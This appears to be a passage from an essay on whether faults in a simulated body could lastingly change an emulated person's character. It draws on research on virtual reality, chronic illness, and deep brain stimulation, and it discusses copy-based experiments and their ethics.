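The concern about depersonalization has held up only for short-lived symptoms. Trials have since confirmed that VR can cause mild feelings of unreality, but the 2023 survey gives no sign that ordinary use causes lasting trouble for most people. Avatars do influence behaviour, though less than the early experiments suggested. There is less evidence on neglected relationships. One of the Vision Pro users reported a minor problem, saying he sometimes argued with his wife because he kept his headset from displaying his eyes to other people.

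Madary and Metzinger were right that too little was known about long immersion, and this has barely changed. Nine years after their paper, Biener and colleagues described the one-week office experiment as the longest study to date. Its participants took the headset off every evening and slept at home. None of the later evidence comes from people who stayed in virtual reality for weeks without a break, whereas an emulated person in a virtual world would have to stay there continuously from the first day.

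## When an altered state becomes an altered character

People mostly recover from a lost night's sleep or a week in a headset because their ordinary life resumes, but a fault in a simulated body could last for years. The mood it caused might fade as the emulated person's brain got used to the fault, or it might persist. The mood might also gradually change the person's habits and values, until repairing the fault no longer restored their old character.

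### Three routes to a lasting change

Adaptation is one way an altered state can become an altered character. Brains adjust to signals that stay constant, which is why regular coffee drinkers get less of a lift from each cup, and why many have headaches and feel sleepy for several days if they give it up.

An emulated brain might adjust to a faulty heartbeat in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's simulated heart runs 20 beats a minute too slow, and that every ten days her brain closes half the gap between the heart rate it expects and the one it receives. After 30 days the gap is only 2.5 beats a minute, and she feels almost normal. If a programmer then repairs the heart, her brain receives 17.5 beats a minute more than it expects. Her normal heart would seem to be racing, and she might be anxious for weeks.

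This kind of change should reverse by itself once the right signal returns, and raising the heart rate a little each day would avoid most of the anxiety. But the emulation can adapt only if its brain model includes the slow adjustments neurons make. Without them, a mood caused by a fault might never fade.

An altered state can also change character through habits and memories. A timid man whose simulated heart never pounds might start speaking up at meetings and find that his colleagues respect him for it. Repairing his heart would bring back the fear, but he would still remember that speaking up had gone well, and by then he might do it without thinking. In a 2010 study by Lally and colleagues, a simple action repeated daily typically took about 66 days to become automatic, though estimates for individuals ranged from 18 to 254 days.

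Programmers could try to prevent such habits by keeping early runs short and letting the man put off big decisions until they had checked his body. Undoing a habit that had already formed would probably take practice. Restoring an earlier saved copy would remove the habit at once, along with everything else he had learned since that copy was made.

The last route is a change of priorities, like the response shift some people undergo after developing locked-in syndrome. An emulated cook with a poor sense of taste might take up the piano and, after a few years, care more about music than food. Restoring her sense of taste wouldn't make her love cooking again, but it would let her find out whether she still could.

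Telling her that the fault was temporary might help her keep her old priorities, but it could also make her less happy. In 2009, Smith and colleagues reported on patients whose bowel surgery had left them with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Those who expected to keep it for life became more satisfied over the next six months, while those who hoped to have it reversed did not.

### Personality after years of illness

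*Personality change associated with chronic diseases* (Jokela, Hakulinen and colleagues, 2014) is the best large study of whether such changes happen in living people. It pooled four American samples with 17,493 people, whose average age was about 56 at the start. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire twice, 4 to 11 years apart. The researchers compared people who developed a chronic disease in between with people who didn't, using a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

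| Trait | Change for each new disease | Equivalent in ordinary ageing |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.44 | 5.5 years of decline |
| Emotional stability | −0.40 | Loss of 1.9 years of improvement |
| Extraversion | −0.25 | 2.5 years of decline |
| Openness to experience | −0.25 | 1.6 years of decline |
| Agreeableness | −0.05 (not significant) | – |

These changes are small. A drop of 0.44 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile for conscientiousness to about the 48th. The changes seem larger when expressed as years of ageing, mainly because personality changes so little with age. Some individual diseases had larger effects, of around 1 to 2 points, or 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

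Stroke, which damages the brain directly, had the largest effects and lowered all five traits. Respiratory disease had the second largest, so an illness apparently doesn't have to start in the brain to affect personality. But respiratory disease also keeps people at home and out of work, and the study can't separate the effects of that from the effects of struggling to breathe. High blood pressure, which people often can't feel, had a somewhat larger overall effect than arthritis, so discomfort doesn't seem to explain the pattern. High blood pressure may damage small blood vessels in the brain.

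The changes were no larger in the samples with longer gaps between questionnaires. This is weak evidence that they level off instead of building up, although two measurements per person can't show what happened in between. Adjusting for changes in depressive symptoms and in how healthy people felt removed about 60 per cent of the link with extraversion and about a third of the links with the other three affected traits. Lower extraversion may therefore partly be a continuing state, since people who feel ill socialise less.

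Cancer survivors showed no lasting change in any trait. Jokela and colleagues point out that cancer was the only disease they studied from which people can fully recover, so the result fits the idea that personality recovers when the body does. But the study couldn't include people who had died of cancer.

Epilepsy provides another hint. *Personality Functioning in Current Epilepsy Patients and People Recovered from Epilepsy* notes that patients tend to be more neurotic, or prone to distress, than healthy people. Other research has found that patients whose seizures stop are less neurotic than those who still have them, though the patients whose seizures stopped may have had milder epilepsy to begin with.

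Personality may also affect health. *Personality Factors and Sick Leave Days*, based on a large German survey, found that people took more sick leave in periods when they were more neurotic. They may have become anxious because they were ill, or stayed home because they were anxious.

Disability has a much larger effect on how satisfied people are with their lives. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on surveys that had followed people in Germany and Britain from before they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. The two studies covered different people, but together they suggest that people can be less satisfied with their lives for years without their personalities changing much.

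In the samples that Jokela and colleagues pooled, people who developed several diseases changed more than people who developed one, and the effects roughly added up. If faults in a simulated body also added up, many small ones could matter as much as one large one.

### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a device like a pacemaker sends artificial signals into the brain through implanted electrodes, most often to control the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Patients still receive all the usual signals from their bodies, so they are more like an emulation with a fault in its brain model than one with a poor simulated body. But many live with the stimulation for years, and they can switch it off.

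In 2006, two interview studies quoted patients who no longer recognized themselves or felt like themselves after surgery for deep brain stimulation (DBS). Philosophers then wrote a great deal about whether stimulation changes personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* and concluded that there was little evidence for the claim. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues cite a figure that only 12.5 per cent of the first-hand studies found significant evidence of a link between stimulation and personality change. They agree that such changes seem to be fairly rare, but argue that the changes matter morally whatever causes them.

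A later review, *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021), also found very little evidence that traits change. But most of the studies were too small to detect a modest effect, and the only randomized trial compared two electrode positions, so it couldn't show what stimulation does compared with no stimulation.

The review found more consistent improvements in patients' ability to pursue their goals at work, with other people and in their free time. Only one study examined whether the goals became more or less important to patients, and its results were mixed, so there is almost no evidence on whether stimulation changes values.

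Individual studies do report changes. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients became less persistent, and their relatives thought they acted with less forethought. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients who had stimulation with 23 on drugs alone. The stimulation group scored about 0.8 standard deviations lower on extraversion, a large difference, but they had been ill for 17 years on average and the drug group for less than nine. Scores on the other four traits were much closer.

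Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked patients and their close relatives to recall any changes since treatment began. Of 17 patients with stimulation, 12 said they had become less extraverted, and 14 of their relatives said the patient had become more neurotic. But relatives also reported more neuroticism in 11 of 15 patients who had a pump delivering medication to the gut instead of electrodes. The disease or the drugs could explain both results.

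The patients with stimulation also tended to rate themselves as more agreeable than before, but their relatives tended to disagree. A programmer who asks only the emulated person about changes might therefore get a flattering answer.

Pugh and colleagues explain why switching the stimulation off often fails to show what changed a patient's behavior. A patient might be outspoken and move easily with the device on, but be quiet and stiff with it off. The electrical pulses may have made him outspoken directly, or he may be outspoken because he enjoys being able to move. To tell which, researchers would need patients who had improved just as much without stimulation, and such patients are hard to find because doctors usually offer stimulation only after other treatments have failed.

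### A mind that runs faster than its body

A body can also send the wrong signals simply because it runs too slowly. If an emulated mind runs 1,000 times faster than a human mind but its simulated or robot body runs at ordinary speed, every bodily response takes 1,000 times longer from the mind's point of view:

subjective delay = real delay × (speed of the mind ÷ speed of the body)

| Event in the body | Real time | Time for the mind |
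|---|---|---|
| The heart speeds up after a fright | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| One breath | 4 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Cortisol falls by half | 1 hour | 42 days |
| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 11 months |
| A full day | 24 hours | 2.7 years |

If an emulated woman's brain ran about 1,000 times faster than her body, she would have forgotten a fright by the time her heart responded. If she quarrelled with her sister and her cortisol took 20 real minutes to peak, the peak would come two weeks later for her, perhaps long after they had made up. At 60 beats a minute, her heart would beat once every 17 subjective minutes. Her brain would probably treat it as stopped or stuck, and could hardly learn to link her feelings with such late responses.

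If the body simulator ran at the same speed as the mind, the ratio would be 1 and the delays would be normal. The simulator would need 1,000 times as much computing power, but so would the brain emulator, and the body's share of the total would stay the same. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that a body takes far less computation than a brain, there would be little reason to save money by running the body slowly.

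A robot is harder to speed up because it has to obey physics, so Hanson proposes making it tiny. A fast mind could also get its heartbeat and hormones from simulated organs that kept pace with it, and it could slow down whenever it needed to use a robot's arms. It would still need a virtual day of the right length, since its sleep cycle would be useless if the sun seemed to take more than a year to set.

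A fast mind would also give programmers less time to notice a mistake. If the mind ran 1,000 times faster than real time, a fault left over a weekend would last about five and a half years for the emulated person. A habit that takes 66 days to form would take about 95 minutes of real time.

Early emulations will probably run near or below human speed, so this is mostly a problem for later ones.

### Tests that only copies allow

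Emulation could allow an experiment that is impossible with living people. Researchers could start copies of one man from the same saved state, give some a normal simulated heart and fix the others' heart rate at 70 beats per minute. They would need several copies of each kind, because chance events would make even identical copies diverge. After a subjective year, they could restore the normal signal to the altered copies and see which differences disappeared.

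Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the normal copies score 50 on a test of boldness and the altered ones score 56. Three months after the repair, the altered copies score 52. Then:

lasting share = (score after repair − normal score) ÷ (altered score − normal score) = (52 − 50) ÷ (56 − 50) = 1/3

So two thirds of the change has reversed. Researchers should also compare what the copies choose when something they care about is at stake, and ask friends of the original man which copies seem most like him.

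Further copies could help show how the change happened. If altered copies who led quiet lives with few decisions became just as bold as the rest, new habits probably weren't the cause. If the boldness disappeared gradually after the repair, without any practice or persuasion, adaptation would be the most likely explanation. Researchers could also use copies to separate the effects of deep brain stimulation from the effects of moving better. They could improve one copy's movement without stimulating its brain and compare it with a stimulated copy that moved equally well.

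But comparing copies shows only what one signal does to one person. All the copies might share some other fault, such as a missing hormone, which would make even the "normal" ones unlike the original man. Researchers could detect this only if they had tested his personality and values before the scan.

The experiment could raise serious ethical problems. Running ten normal and ten altered copies for a year would add up to 20 years of somebody's life, half of it with a heart that didn't work properly. Some copies might be miserable, and deleting copies afterwards might amount to killing them. The original man could agree to all this before the scan, but it isn't clear that he could consent on behalf of copies who later changed their minds. A contented altered copy might also refuse the repair.

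Pugh and colleagues hold that a medical trial should minimize harm to its participants and have an important clinical goal. By that standard, researchers should start with brief, mild changes, let any copy stop, and promise to keep running the copies that want to continue. Skipping the tests is also risky, because an undetected fault could affect every later emulation that used the same simulated body.

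### Corruption or growth

Not every lasting change is bad. People usually hope to be different at 50 from how they were at 20. One way to tell growth from corruption is to ask whether the earlier and later selves would both endorse the change once they understood how it happened.

| Does the earlier self endorse it? | Does the later self endorse it? | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A shy man becomes relaxed with strangers | Growth |
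| No | No | A patient father becomes irritable and hates it | Corruption |
| Yes | No | A woman has her grief removed and then misses it | A mistake to undo if possible |
| No | Yes | A composer stops writing music and doesn't mind | Disputed |

Somebody could start a copy of an emulation saved before the change, describe what had happened and ask for its opinion, which is impossible with a living person's earlier self. That copy would also be a person, so nobody should do this casually.

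People can endorse a change in themselves without liking it. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, discusses patients who disliked a change but still thought it reflected who they were. Someone who has been ill for decades may find it hard to live as a healthy person and still regard the healthy person as the real one. Gilbert's team found that, among patients who felt they had become strangers to themselves, some felt they were getting worse and were powerless to stop it, while others felt they were getting back the self they had before the disease.

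In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a man with Parkinson's disease who was manic when his stimulator was on and severely disabled when it was off. Doctors asked him to choose between the two while it was off and he could think clearly. He chose to have it on, although he knew this meant living in a psychiatric hospital. The mania was still a symptom, but he had accepted it in advance so that he could move.

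The composer who no longer minds is the hardest case. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Graham discusses, distinguishes interests in pleasant experiences from "critical" interests in what makes a life good. He thinks that when people lose the ability to judge their lives as a whole, others should follow their earlier judgments. But the composer may still have that ability. If so, Dworkin's argument doesn't justify putting her earlier judgments above her current ones, and an outsider would need some other reason to overrule her.

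Restoring the missing signal and asking her again, after her brain has had time to adjust, might provide one. If she goes back to composing and is horrified that she ever stopped, her contentment was probably a symptom. If she still prefers her new life, the change looks more like growth.

Even this test assumes that she judges best with her original body's signals, which may be wrong. *Becoming more oneself?* describes the experiences of 18 people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some felt more themselves with the artificial signal than without it. Others found some of their new behaviour alien, but their basic values didn't seem to change. If the composer had been depressed all her life, restoring her old body chemistry might only bring back the depression, and her verdict in that state would deserve less weight.

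Endorsement also can't show that a change is good for anyone else. A cruel man might gladly approve of becoming crueller, both before and after it happens.

Such changes in character matter for plans that rely on emulated people to keep human values, such as having copies of trusted people supervise powerful AI systems. If a fault in the simulated body made one copy slightly more reckless, all the copies would probably change in the same direction, so they would be poor judges of one another. They might also sincerely say that nothing was wrong. People who depended on them would need to compare their decisions regularly with those of the original person, or of a saved copy that hadn't spent years in the same body.
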